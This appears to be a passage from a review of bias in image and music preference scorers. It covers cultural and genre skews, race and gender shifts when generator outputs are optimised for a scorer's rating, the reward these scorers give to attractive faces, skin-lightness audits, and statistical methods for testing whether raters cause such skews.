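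Many of these words also have other uses. "White" can describe snow, a wall or a dress, and "African" can describe a sunset or an elephant. "Buddhist temple" and "Hindu temple" are common phrases in travel photography, while few people would write "Muslim mosque". Some of the score differences between religions could therefore result from the predictor scoring scenic pictures higher.

The source of an image may matter too. Among images with scores of at least 4.5, the most common websites were mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Among those with scores of 6.5 or more, sites where artists and photographers share or sell their work were much more prominent. A word that is common in product listings but rare in photographers' titles would get a low PMI, regardless of who was pictured. The collection also includes only images with English captions, so much of the world's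 web was excluded before scoring.

### Pictures of ten countries

The museum and caption tests have no ratings from people in the cultures concerned. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) includes such ratings for AI-generated images of everyday life in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four generators made 3,637 images from 983 prompts about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates.

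Three people from the relevant country rated each image for its match to the prompt, its quality and its overall merit, and flagged stereotypes. Each country had at least 25 raters, who were born there and spent most of their childhood there. A good match included details that the prompt left out but that local people would expect, such as a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. In 44% of the ratings, raters found something missing or wrong.

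Nayak and colleagues then compared the ratings with those of automatic metrics. VIEScore asks GPT-4o to judge an image. UnifiedReward is a scorer built by training a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, on human preferences and scores. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Compared with human ratings | Match to prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |
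| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL without the extra training | 0.17 | 0.14 |

UnifiedReward's correlation for image quality was 0.17. DeQA, a model made specifically to judge quality, had a correlation of about zero. HPS v2 did relatively well on quality but poorly on the overall score.

Each rater has personal quirks, so a metric that captured exactly what raters have in common would agree with any one of them better than another rater does. For the match to the prompt, its correlation with a single rater would be about √0.38, or 0.62. The best metrics reached at most half of that, although they seem to come close to the level of agreement between raters.

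Nayak and colleagues suggest that HPS v2 did poorly overall because its training data had too little variety in raters and prompts, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that HPS v2 learned to give image quality more weight than their raters did. Their raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with the match to the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45), while people comparing two images side by side, as HPS v2's raters did, often give more weight to quality.

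The correlations also pool all ten countries, so they don't show whether the metrics agree better with Canadians or Germans than with Iranians or Indians. Weak agreement in every country would suggest a general fault rather than a cultural bias. One result that points to a general fault is that UnifiedReward's training nearly doubled the model's agreement with raters on how well images match the prompt, even though the training wasn't aimed at cultural content.

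Raters within a country also differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Chilean raters aged 18 to 24 gave an average of 0.77 for how well images matched the prompt, while those aged 45 or over gave 0.45. There were only 35 Chilean raters, and the age groups did not all rate the same images, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, the Chilean average in such a dataset can depend on which Chileans took part.

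### Later tests of culture

Scorers can learn to predict these judgements better. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, turned CulturalFrames into 3,323 pairs of images and trained a small vision-language model on most of them. The model chose the image that raters had scored higher 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore (which uses a model's judgement of whether the image shows what the prompt describes), 72.5% for GPT-4o, 68.0% for PickScore and 52.6% for CLIPScore. Guessing would give 50%.

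Part of this lead comes from how Chang and Chen set up the test. They removed pairs with similar human scores and tuned only their own model on the rest. They reserved about 15% of the pairs, roughly 500, for the final test, so the margin of error is about three percentage points. They also instructed their model to look for culturally accurate details, and without that instruction its accuracy fell to 74.7%.

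The examples are mostly about knowledge rather than taste. Raters rejected one picture of feijoada, a Brazilian black-bean stew, partly because it seemed to contain peas. PickScore can fail to penalize such a mistake even if Brazilians and its raters have the same taste in images.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested image-editing models by having them edit pictures five times in a row to represent a particular country. Raters from that country gave the results sharply lower scores as the edits continued. CLIPScore stayed level or rose slightly, and an aesthetic scorer's ratings did not reflect the loss of cultural detail. Repeated editing also damages image quality, which was half of the human score, so culture explains only part of the drop.

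The editors also tended to turn pictures into drawings or paintings when the target was a country other than the US, while American versions stayed photographs. A scorer that rates photographs higher would therefore give the American versions higher scores, even if the country itself had no effect on its scoring.

Developers who use general vision-language models as scorers face a related problem. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that critiques of Western art by 15 such models scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than their critiques of Chinese art. The gap was 0.93 for landscapes alone, so it doesn't come from a difference in subject. These scores measure how well the models write about art, not how they rate its beauty. The gap varies a lot by model, and GPT-5.2 had almost none.

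### Pop and jazz

SongEval, a model that predicts how good people will find a song, is a clearer example of how one style can become a stand-in for quality. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,131 of SongEval's 2,399 training songs were pop, with an average rating of 3.50. The 67 jazz songs averaged 2.44, and the 262 classical pieces averaged 2.73.

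They then ran SongEval on two sets of real recordings, each with equal numbers from ten genres. In one set, pop again averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, and the other set had similar gaps. They also trained a separate program to recognise pop. Recordings that this program rated as closer to pop tended to get higher SongEval scores, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 in the two sets.

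This could have been a correct prediction of popular taste, so Zhang and colleagues compared SongEval's choices with people's:

| Pairing | SongEval prefers the first | People prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| Pop and jazz | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Pop and classical | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| Pop and rock | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Pop and hip-hop | 82.4% | 83.2% |

People liked pop more than most other genres, but SongEval exaggerated this preference and reversed people's ranking of pop and jazz. Some genre pairings may involve only a few comparisons.

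The low scores for jazz may come from the training songs rather than from raters who disliked jazz. Music generators made those songs and may have been worse at jazz than at pop. If so, the scorer would have learned to give jazz low scores, including good recordings by real musicians, even if the raters judged each song fairly. The same could happen with images if a generator draws one culture's clothes or buildings badly.

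Zhang and colleagues retrained SongEval with a method that gives more weight to songs the model predicts badly and evens out errors across genres. The correlations with pop-likeness fell to 0.62 and 0.68, and agreement with people's choices rose from 68.7% to 71.5%. The retrained model ranked pop above jazz exactly as often as people did, but it still ranked pop above classical music and rock more often than people did, by a slightly wider margin than before.

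## Does the score depend on the person in the picture?

The score depends on the person in the picture for most of the scorers tested. HPS and ImageReward rank White people above others in otherwise similar pictures, and optimising a picture for either scorer usually turns a non-White subject White. Four scorers trained on preference pairs give markedly higher scores to attractive faces. The evidence on skin colour alone is weaker. The LAION predictor seems to favour darker skin in AI-generated pictures, but it tends to score real photographs lower when the skin is made either lighter or darker.

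### Matched pictures of different people

Ordinary photographs of different people also differ in lighting, pose and clothes, so comparing their scores reveals little about the scorer. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore used counterfactual image sets, groups of AI-generated pictures that differ mainly in one attribute, such as the person's race or gender. One of their three collections shows faces, and the other two show people in various jobs and settings. They paired the pictures with prompts such as "a photo of a friendly person" and scored them with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and plain CLIP.

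For each scorer, collection and prompt, they fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

Here β₂ is the average score gap between pictures of women and men, β₁ is the gaps between races, and β₃ shows whether the gender gap differs by race. All scores are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, so a β₂ of 0.5 would mean that pictures of women score half a standard deviation higher than pictures of men. If a scorer measured only picture quality, and the matched pictures were equally good, all three would be close to zero.

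On average across the scorers, 27 of the 30 prompts with the biggest gender gaps named an occupation. Faces generally scored higher for jobs held mostly by people of the same gender, according to US employment statistics. The exceptions all favored men, whose faces scored higher for a substantial number of jobs with a female majority. Gaps were smaller in pictures where a uniform or workplace already indicated the job.

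A scorer can inherit this pattern from an encoder such as CLIP, rather than from raters, if captions with the word "nurse" usually accompany pictures of women in the encoder's training data.

Race is harder to explain this way. The researchers ranked the pictures within each matched group and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people first and Asian people last for both flattering prompts and unflattering ones such as "dishonest." VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones, which looks more like a stereotype about character. CLIP generally ranked Black people last. The differences were smaller for CLIP, PickScore and VQAScore than for HPS and ImageReward.

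Average ranks don't show how big a difference is, since a picture that always wins by a tiny margin gets a perfect rank. The pictures are also imperfectly matched, with differences in earrings, facial hair and backgrounds. Because they were made by image generators, some groups may look better drawn than others. The regressions tested a very large number of prompts at a 5% significance threshold, so chance alone would produce some significant results, but not the same ranking across collections.

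### Raising the score can change the person

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used noise optimisation to test what happens when a developer steers a generator towards higher scores. Each prompt, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. To vary the people in the starting pictures, they searched for noise that would make the generator draw, say, an Asian female doctor from this prompt. They then optimised the noise for 100 steps and compared the person in the picture before and after.

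Some faces will change no matter what the score rewards, so the test needs a baseline. The researchers used Incompression, a formula that was not trained on pictures or ratings. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, and measures how much fine detail each block contains. The formula rewards fine detail according to the main text but penalises it according to the supplement. Any change in race under this formula must come from the optimisation, the generator or the way the researchers labelled race, although they concede that the formula may not be perfectly neutral.

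Of the 1,800 starting pictures, 62% showed someone labelled White. The last column below follows from the reported counts and rates:

| Score that was raised | Non-White subjects who became White | White subjects who became non-White | White share of all pictures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 0.9% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 3.3% | 90% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.4% | 67% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 21.6% | 54% |
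| LAION predictor | 19.9% | 36.4% | 44% |
| Incompression (baseline) | 19.6% | 9.7% | 61% |

The second column averages the rates for Asian, Black and Latino subjects, so the 78 Latino subjects count as much as the 461 Black ones.

The baseline, an untrained formula, turned about a fifth of non-White subjects White but left the overall mix almost unchanged. HPS and ImageReward turned far more non-White subjects White. PickScore and the LAION predictor turned about as many non-White subjects White as the baseline did, and they turned more White subjects non-White. Scorers therefore do not all shift subjects toward White.

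HPS and PickScore both build on CLIP, but their results fall on opposite sides of CLIP's. This suggests that preference training can push the same kind of encoder in either direction, though it doesn't show whether the raters, the images or the prompts caused the difference. The sizes of the differences are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used default settings that give each scorer a different weight.

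The weakest part of this test is the labelling of race. The researchers took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender, and averaged CLIP's numbers for each of eight groups. They then gave each generated picture the label of the group with the closest average. They don't report checking these labels against human judgement. A picture of a firefighter beside a truck could be closer to one group's average because of its lighting or composition, and a scorer built on CLIP might shift CLIP's numbers without changing what a person would see. The researchers aimed for all four races equally in the starting pictures, but the method labelled 1,114 of them White and only 147 Asian. Either the search for suitable noise often failed or the method labels too many pictures White.

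Two results suggest that labelling errors can't explain the whole shift. ImageReward, which is built on BLIP instead of CLIP, had nearly as strong an effect as HPS. And when the researchers reversed the optimisation to lower the HPS score, only about 25% of non-White subjects became White, while 31% of White subjects became non-White, compared with 5% under the baseline. A method that labelled nearly everyone White would not produce this reversal.

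Gender changed less often. Raising the ImageReward score turned 39% of women into men, against 9% for the baseline and 16% for HPS.

In a separate test, the prompts asked for a full-body photo of a man or woman, often doing an everyday activity such as riding a bike or eating pizza. With optimisation for PickScore, the share of pictures that an automatic classifier flagged as sexualised rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The researchers acknowledge that such classifiers may flag women more readily, so they also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting the face. That share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

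PickScore's raters could well be the source. They wrote their own prompts, so those who wanted sexualised pictures could request them and then vote for them. Nobody has tested this by having other people judge the same pairs of images.

### Do people confuse an attractive face with a good picture?

Mannering and colleagues began their audit with people instead of scorers. Each of their 47 participants ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were real photographs from a collection of celebrity faces, but participants believed all four were AI-generated. They then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

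The main comparison used only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to place the face they found more attractive above the other, both when asked about "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and when asked about "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording. These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the effects are.

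To get a sense of size, the researchers simulated a leaderboard. Public leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which come from chess and follow the same logic as the Bradley-Terry model:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

They first matched the less attractive real face in each set against the more attractive AI-generated one, then did the reverse:

| Match | Average attractiveness, real and AI | Elo rating, real and AI |
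|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real against more attractive AI | 34.1 and 67.9 | 1438 and 1562 |
| More attractive real against less attractive AI | 63.5 and 53.7 | 1506 and 1494 |

The 124-point gap in the first match means the AI faces would win about 67% of the time. For comparison, fine-tuning with the Arena scorer raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 points. In the second match, the real faces won about 52% of the time. In the first match, asking about fidelity reduced the AI faces' lead only from 131 points to 117.

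The simulation reuses the participants' rankings, so it isn't separate evidence. Real leaderboards also don't sort faces by attractiveness before matching them. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so someone who had just put a face first may have called it attractive to be consistent, which would exaggerate the link between attractiveness and rank.

The researchers' test with 40 edited facial attributes shows how closely each scorer's output followed the strength of an edit:

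| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation with another attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes, −0.39 |
| LAION predictor | 0.31 or less | blond hair, 0.37 |
| CLIP | 0.27 or less | heavy make-up, −0.33 |

For the last two, the researchers list only the five strongest correlations. "Attractive" is not among them, so its correlation can be no stronger than the fifth.

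They use the LAION predictor as a control even though it was trained on human ratings. With a limit of 0.31, its link with attractiveness could be as strong as ImageReward's, so the contrast between scorers with and without preference training is less clear than they suggest. Four of the predictor's five strongest correlations, in which they see no pattern, are with traits more typical of women in such photographs (blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and no moustache). This fits the predictor's higher scores for pictures whose captions mention women.

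ImageReward's lower scores for narrow eyes may be connected to its low ranking of Asian people in the matched pictures. But narrowing the eyes might also make a face look like it is squinting, so the connection needs further testing.

Editing software can change more than the chosen attribute, so the researchers also tested unedited faces. They ran HPSv3, the only one of the five preference scorers whose training included real photographs, on two collections of them. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 in both, a moderate link that accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Attractiveness was still the best predictor among the 40 attributes, by a wide margin.

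More detailed captions, written for each picture by a language model, tended to weaken the link in the edited pictures, and for ImageReward they removed it. But a prompt does not always prevent the effect. The researchers asked a generator called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the noise to raise the HPS v2.1 score. As the score rose, the average attractiveness predicted by another model went from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the pictures moved further from the request.

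Attractiveness is also a judgement by raters, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels behind their attractiveness model reflect particular groups of annotators. People's tastes in faces only partly overlap, so an audit with another group's labels could find a weaker or stronger link. The results show that faces that some people consider attractive are rewarded in preference data, but they don't show whether that standard of beauty is specific to one culture.

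### Changing only the skin

For *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu changed a much smaller thing. Xu took 210 real photographs of faces and made the skin 5, 10 or 15 points lighter or darker on a lightness scale that runs from 0 to 100. Everything outside the skin stayed the same. Xu did this to 54 AI-generated faces as well, and compared each edited picture's score with the original's:

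change = score of edited picture − score of original

A scorer that favours light skin should reward lightening and penalise darkening, instead of penalising both. Xu summarises the difference between the two directions in one number, negative when darker versions score higher and positive when lighter versions do. The audit also includes a best-of-n test, in which the scorer picks one of four pictures. Its results are in degrees on a standard measure of skin tone, minus the drift from picking at random.

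| Scorer | Lean, AI-generated faces | Lean, real faces | Best-of-four drift, AI-generated | Best-of-four drift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | 26.1° darker | 0.2° lighter* |
| PickScore | −0.051* | −0.008* | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPS v2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | +0.014* | +0.016* | 0.2° darker* | 1.3° darker* |

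An asterisk marks results that could easily be chance. The first two columns use each scorer's own scale, so only the degrees are comparable between scorers.

From the AI-generated faces alone, Xu would have concluded that the LAION predictor favours darker skin, and that best-of-n selection turns this preference into a shift of about one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use. On real faces, the preference was much smaller and favoured lighter skin. The main pattern there was a penalty in both directions, lighter and darker, averaging about 0.07 points for the LAION predictor. PickScore had the same pattern.

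Xu attributes the result for AI-generated faces to the way the generator renders different skin tones. That explanation is incomplete, because each edited picture is compared with its own original, which has the same composition and lighting. Perhaps the generator makes skin too bright in general, so darkening it looks like an improvement. The AI-generated faces also came from only three scenes, so the two groups differ in more than their origin.

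Whether a test on AI-generated pictures is misleading depends on how developers use the scorer, so a result that applies to one use may not hold for another. Developers use the LAION predictor to filter photographs from the web, where its behaviour on real faces matters most. In best-of-n selection or fine-tuning, all the pictures come from a generator, so a bias that appears only in generated pictures has real effects.

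### The placebo test

A scorer that penalizes edited skin may be reacting to skin in particular or to edits of any kind. To test this, Mingyang Xu applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin. The resulting penalty was 0.81 times the skin penalty for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore. Neither ratio differs clearly from 1, so the penalty does not seem to be specific to skin.

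But this placebo is flawed, because making the skin 10 points lighter has the same effect on the contrast between skin and surroundings as making the surroundings 10 points darker. In both cases the face no longer matches the light around it, and the scorers may be penalising this mismatch instead of every change to the original.

Xu's other two placebos help here because they change the whole picture, one by shifting all the colours and the other by blurring the image. The LAION predictor penalised the colour shift less than half as much as the skin edit, so the mismatch explanation remains possible. It penalised blur about six times as much. PickScore penalised the colour shift about as much as the skin edit, but it scored strongly blurred pictures higher than the originals. HPS v2 penalised none of the edits, and ImageReward clearly penalised only blur. The term "fidelity preference" therefore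 fits the LAION predictor reasonably well, fits PickScore only partly, and doesn't fit HPS v2 or ImageReward.

A similar test failed to isolate the effect of body shape. Xu stretched or squeezed the torso in AI-generated pictures, and nearly every scorer rated the originals highest. But scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and had almost no relation to the person's measured width (0.004). Without a measure of distortion, this could have been mistaken for a preference about body shape. The low scores for "chubby" faces should be read with caution for the same reason, since that edit also changes the shape of the face.

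Xu also checked whether the skin results differed between seven ethnic groups, using 30 photographs of each. For the LAION predictor, the difference between the two groups furthest apart looked significant (p = 0.014), but there are 21 possible pairs, and a test of all seven groups together found no significant difference. Only HPS v2 had differences that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It gave lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces, and darker versions of Black faces, higher scores by tiny amounts.

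### Gender and race in the training data

Unlike the tests so far, a study by Cai and colleagues examined the choices raters made, using two preference datasets, HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic. They took pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman, and grouped the pairs by activity, such as baking or running. In HPD v2, raters chose the picture of the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the picture of the woman more often for 11 of 18.

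Neither split is strong evidence on its own. If a coin toss decided each activity, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 nearly half the time. But each scorer leans the same way as the dataset it was trained on. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of activity, gender and ethnic group and scored them against prompts that included only "person" and the ethnic group. HPS v2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. PickScore scored women 0.12 higher, close to plain CLIP's 0.07.

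The evidence on race is less convincing. Pictures of White people account for 43% of the preferences in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but raters who ignored race would produce the same figures if the pictures they chose between showed White people that often.

The results for race also don't support the researchers' conclusion that the scorers amplified the datasets' biases. HPS v2.0 gave pictures of White people the lowest scores of all seven groups and pictures of Middle Eastern people the highest. PickScore gave its highest scores to pictures of East Asian people.

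Fine-tuning a video generator with these scorers changed how often it showed men. When prompts gave an ethnic group but no gender, 90% of the people in the original generator's videos were men. The share rose to 96% with HPS v2.0 and fell to 61% with HPS v2.1 and 69% with PickScore.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the racial makeup of the videos. Cai and colleagues report each group's share as a deviation from an even split, and these deviations are consistent only if the split excludes groups that never appeared. On that reading, 374 of 420 videos showed a White person before fine-tuning, 364 did after fine-tuning with HPS v2.0, 390 with HPS v2.1 and 371 with PickScore. By this count, HPS v2.1 made the imbalance slightly worse, although the researchers describe it as an improvement. The original videos included five Black and seven East Asian people, but those generated after fine-tuning with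 either version of HPS included no one from either group.

Their most informative experiment used the same pictures with different labels. They made 2.94 million pairs, each with a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing. They trained one scorer on labels in which the man always won and another on labels in which the woman always won. The first scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, and the second scored women 0.74 higher than men. The video generator produced 98% men after fine-tuning with the first scorer and 65% men after fine-tuning with the second. Labels alone can therefore create a large gender bias, although no real group of raters is as one-sided as these labels.

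### Do the audits contradict each other?

The four audits vary different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement:

| Audit | What differs between pictures | Type of picture | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | the person's race or gender | AI-generated | HPS and ImageReward rank White people first |
| Mannering and colleagues | one facial attribute | edited and real photographs | four scorers strongly reward attractiveness |
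| *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* | skin lightness only | AI-generated and real | little consistent lean on real faces |
| Cai and colleagues | race or gender named in the prompt | AI-generated | HPS v2.0 scores men higher |

A scorer can rank pictures of White people first and still not score a given photograph higher when the person's skin is lightened. Suppose it gives every picture of a Black person 0.5 points less than a matching picture of a White person, and takes off 0.07 points for any edit. Xu's test would find only the 0.07, because it compares each picture with an edited copy of itself and the 0.5 cancels out. Race also involves hair and facial features, which a change in skin lightness does not alter. The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion, but Xu writes that the results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

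The two audits' results agree for the LAION predictor. Optimising for it reduced the share of White subjects from 62% to 44%, and it favoured darker skin in AI-generated faces. The results differ for HPS. Best-of-four selection with HPS v2 favoured darker skin among AI-generated faces, while noise optimisation with HPS made nearly all subjects White. Both results are possible if HPS responds mainly to features other than skin tone.

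The results on gender differ partly because the name HPS covers several scorers. Version 2.0 scores men higher, and version 2.1 scores women slightly higher. When Mannering and colleagues used version 2.1 with prompts for a plain face, 61 of 300 optimised faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts about occupations and found that the changes in the two directions were nearly balanced with HPS.

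Two audits still disagree about HPS. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks White people highest, whereas Cai and colleagues found that HPS v2.0 scores them lowest, about half a standard deviation below Middle Eastern people. One audit used prompts about traits and occupations, and the other used prompts about everyday activities. The pictures differ too, since Cai and colleagues generated theirs separately for each group instead of matching them. The version may also differ, because Abdel Magid and colleagues call their scorer only HPS and cite the paper on version 2. Running both versions on both sets of pictures, with both sets of prompts, would show which of these differences matters, but neither team reports doing so.

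## How can one test whether the raters caused a skew?

The most direct test is to retrain the same scorer on another group's ratings of the same images and see whether the skew changes. No known published study has done this with the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward, MPS or HPS. Researchers have run weaker tests, mostly on smaller models or on general vision-language models. Some of the largest group differences they report could come from too few ratings per group.

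Six tests bear on the question, and they need different data:

| Test | Data needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Split the variance of the ratings | several raters from each group on the same images | Do the groups rank images differently? |
| Compare the scorer with each group | the same ratings, plus the scorer's outputs | Whose taste does the scorer match? |
| Retrain on one group's ratings | images, ratings with group labels, training code | Does the skew change with the raters? |
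| Reweight the ratings | group labels and a target population | Would a different mix of raters change the scores? |
| Influence functions | the scorer's weights and every judgement with a rater ID | Whose judgements produced the score? |
| Compare encoders | the encoder before and after training | Was the skew there before anyone rated an image? |

### Do the groups rank images differently?

Changing the mix of raters can change the ranking only through a group-by-image effect. To look for one, the auditor adds a group term to the earlier breakdown of ratings into shared and private taste:

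rating = overall mean + image + rater + (group × image) + residual

The rater part includes any generosity the rater's group shares. The group × image part is how much more a group likes this image than the other parts predict, and the residual contains the rater's individual taste and inconsistency.

In an invented example, group B gives every image one point more than group A, while group C has different taste:

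| Image | A | B | C | Half A, half B | Half A, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Ink painting | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 |

Mixing B into the pool raises both scores and leaves the photograph ahead. Mixing C in puts the painting ahead. The algebra is short. If the same people rated images x and y, subtracting one average from the other removes the overall mean and the rater part, which leaves (apart from the residual)

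score(x) − score(y) = image(x) − image(y) + Σ (group's share) × [group effect on x − group effect on y]

Only the last term depends on the mix of groups. Generosity still matters to a developer who filters at a fixed threshold, because generous raters push more images over 6.5 without changing how the images rank.

To estimate the group-by-image effect for two groups, the auditor takes the difference between their average ratings of each image. A constant gap in generosity doesn't affect how much these differences vary from image to image, but chance does:

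V(observed differences) = V(real differences) + σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters per image in each group, and σ is the standard deviation of ratings within a group, after removing each rater's generosity. With 10 raters from each group and σ = 2, chance contributes a variance of 0.8. If the observed variance is 1.0, only 0.2 of it is real, which is a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. An auditor who skipped the subtraction would report a standard deviation of 1.0, more than twice the true figure.

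The formula assumes that each image was rated by a new sample of people, which is wrong if the same few people rated everything. In a small group, one person who loves ink paintings will raise the group's average for every ink painting, and that person's preference will look like the group's. Having the same people rate more images doesn't help with this, but adding raters does because each person then has less effect on the average.

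The type of image matters too. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) measured how much a person's own ratings improve a prediction based on other raters. Adding 100 of the person's ratings raised the prediction's rank correlation with that person's other ratings from 0.640 to 0.676 for PARA's photographs, and from 0.421 to 0.627 for LAPIS's artworks. Individual ratings differ much more from the crowd's for art, so an audit that uses only photographs could miss a difference between groups that matters for paintings.

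### Whose taste does the scorer match?

A difference between groups doesn't show which group's ratings the scorer matches more closely. One can check by correlating its scores with each group's ratings of the same images. But the result also depends on how much each group's members agree with one another, because no scorer can closely match the ratings of a group whose members disagree.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way of comparing agreement within and between groups. They start with Krippendorff's alpha:

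alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement between pairs of raters) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For agreement within a group, both raters in each pair come from that group. For agreement across groups, a measure known as cross-replication reliability takes one rater from the group and one from outside it. Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

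An index near 1 means that group members agree with outsiders about as much as with each other. A higher value suggests a shared perspective. A value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, often because the group contains subgroups with different views.

Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether an index could be due to chance by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles, leaving the ratings unchanged, and recalculating the index. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a more extreme value. Shuffling profiles rather than ratings keeps each rater's habits intact, so that one enthusiastic rater's habits aren't mistaken for a group's.

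The method was applied to text, not images. In one dataset, 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether social media posts were offensive. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, led by sub-Saharan Africa at 1.36. The region around China had an index of 1.00, which suggests no shared perspective. But its raters over 50 had an index of 2.23, and those between 30 and 50 had 0.41. An audit by region alone would have missed this age difference, and a pool like HPSv3's, with few people over 40, could misrepresent a country even if every rater came from there.

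The index divides one small number by another (0.137 by 0.061 for the over-50s), so a small error in either can change it a lot. It also depends on how people use the scale. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, White men had a high index of 1.26. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the men's strong agreement to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The equivalent for images is rating generously, so an auditor interested in rankings should first subtract each person's average rating.

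To apply the same idea to a scorer, the auditor can use a standard correction from psychology:

corrected agreement = correlation with the group's average / √(reliability of that average)

For n raters whose ratings correlate at r on average, the reliability is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Suppose r is 0.25 in both groups, but one group supplied four times as many ratings:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
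| Ratings per image | 20 | 5 |
| Scorer's correlation with the group's average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of the average | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Corrected agreement | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The scorer seems to favour group A's taste, but almost all of the gap comes from the number of ratings.

### Women aged 22 to 25 with a degree

The largest comparison of models with rater groups doesn't make this correction. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) had 19 vision-language models judge PARA's photographs as positive, normal or negative. They sorted the human ratings into the same three levels and compared the models with raters of each gender, age band and education level. For overall visual appeal, 17 models came closest to women, 17 to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education.

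The similarity score measures the distance between probability distributions, but each answer is a single category, so the score is just how often the model's category matches the group's. A group with more raters per photograph has steadier averages, which fall less often into the wrong category by chance. If women, people in their early twenties and graduates supplied more of PARA's ratings, most models would match them better even if all groups had the same taste.

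Having 19 models adds limited evidence because all of them were evaluated against the same human ratings, so any error in those ratings would affect every result. Six of the models also belong to one series. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of raters from each group would show how much of the pattern remains.

Group size can't explain another of their results. When Li and colleagues asked which emotion a photograph evokes, 17 models gave answers closest to women's. After they named a gender in the prompt, 17 gave answers closest to men's. The human answers were the same both times, so the models must have responded to the wording. A developer who uses a general vision-language model as a scorer can therefore change whose judgements it matches by rewording the prompt, without collecting new ratings.

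### Do old scores fit new people?

Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, tested whether the average scores in AADB, a photograph dataset rated by paid online workers, predict what other people like. They recruited 165 people in the US, mostly through university mailing lists. Each person saw 100 pairs of AADB photographs and chose the one they enjoyed more, or gave no preference. The AADB scores predicted 42.7% of the answers, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three outcomes.

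Accuracy ranged from 28.75% for one person to 57.5% for another. Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's taste significantly better than others'. The range doesn't support this. Those percentages correspond to 23 and 46 correct predictions out of 80, the number of pairs that only one person saw. If the scores fitted everybody equally well, the standard deviation from chance would be

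√(0.427 × 0.573 / 80) = 0.055

Among 165 people, the lowest and highest values would then typically be about 28% and 57%, almost exactly the observed range. The scores may well fit some people better than others, but detecting this would take many more pairs per person.

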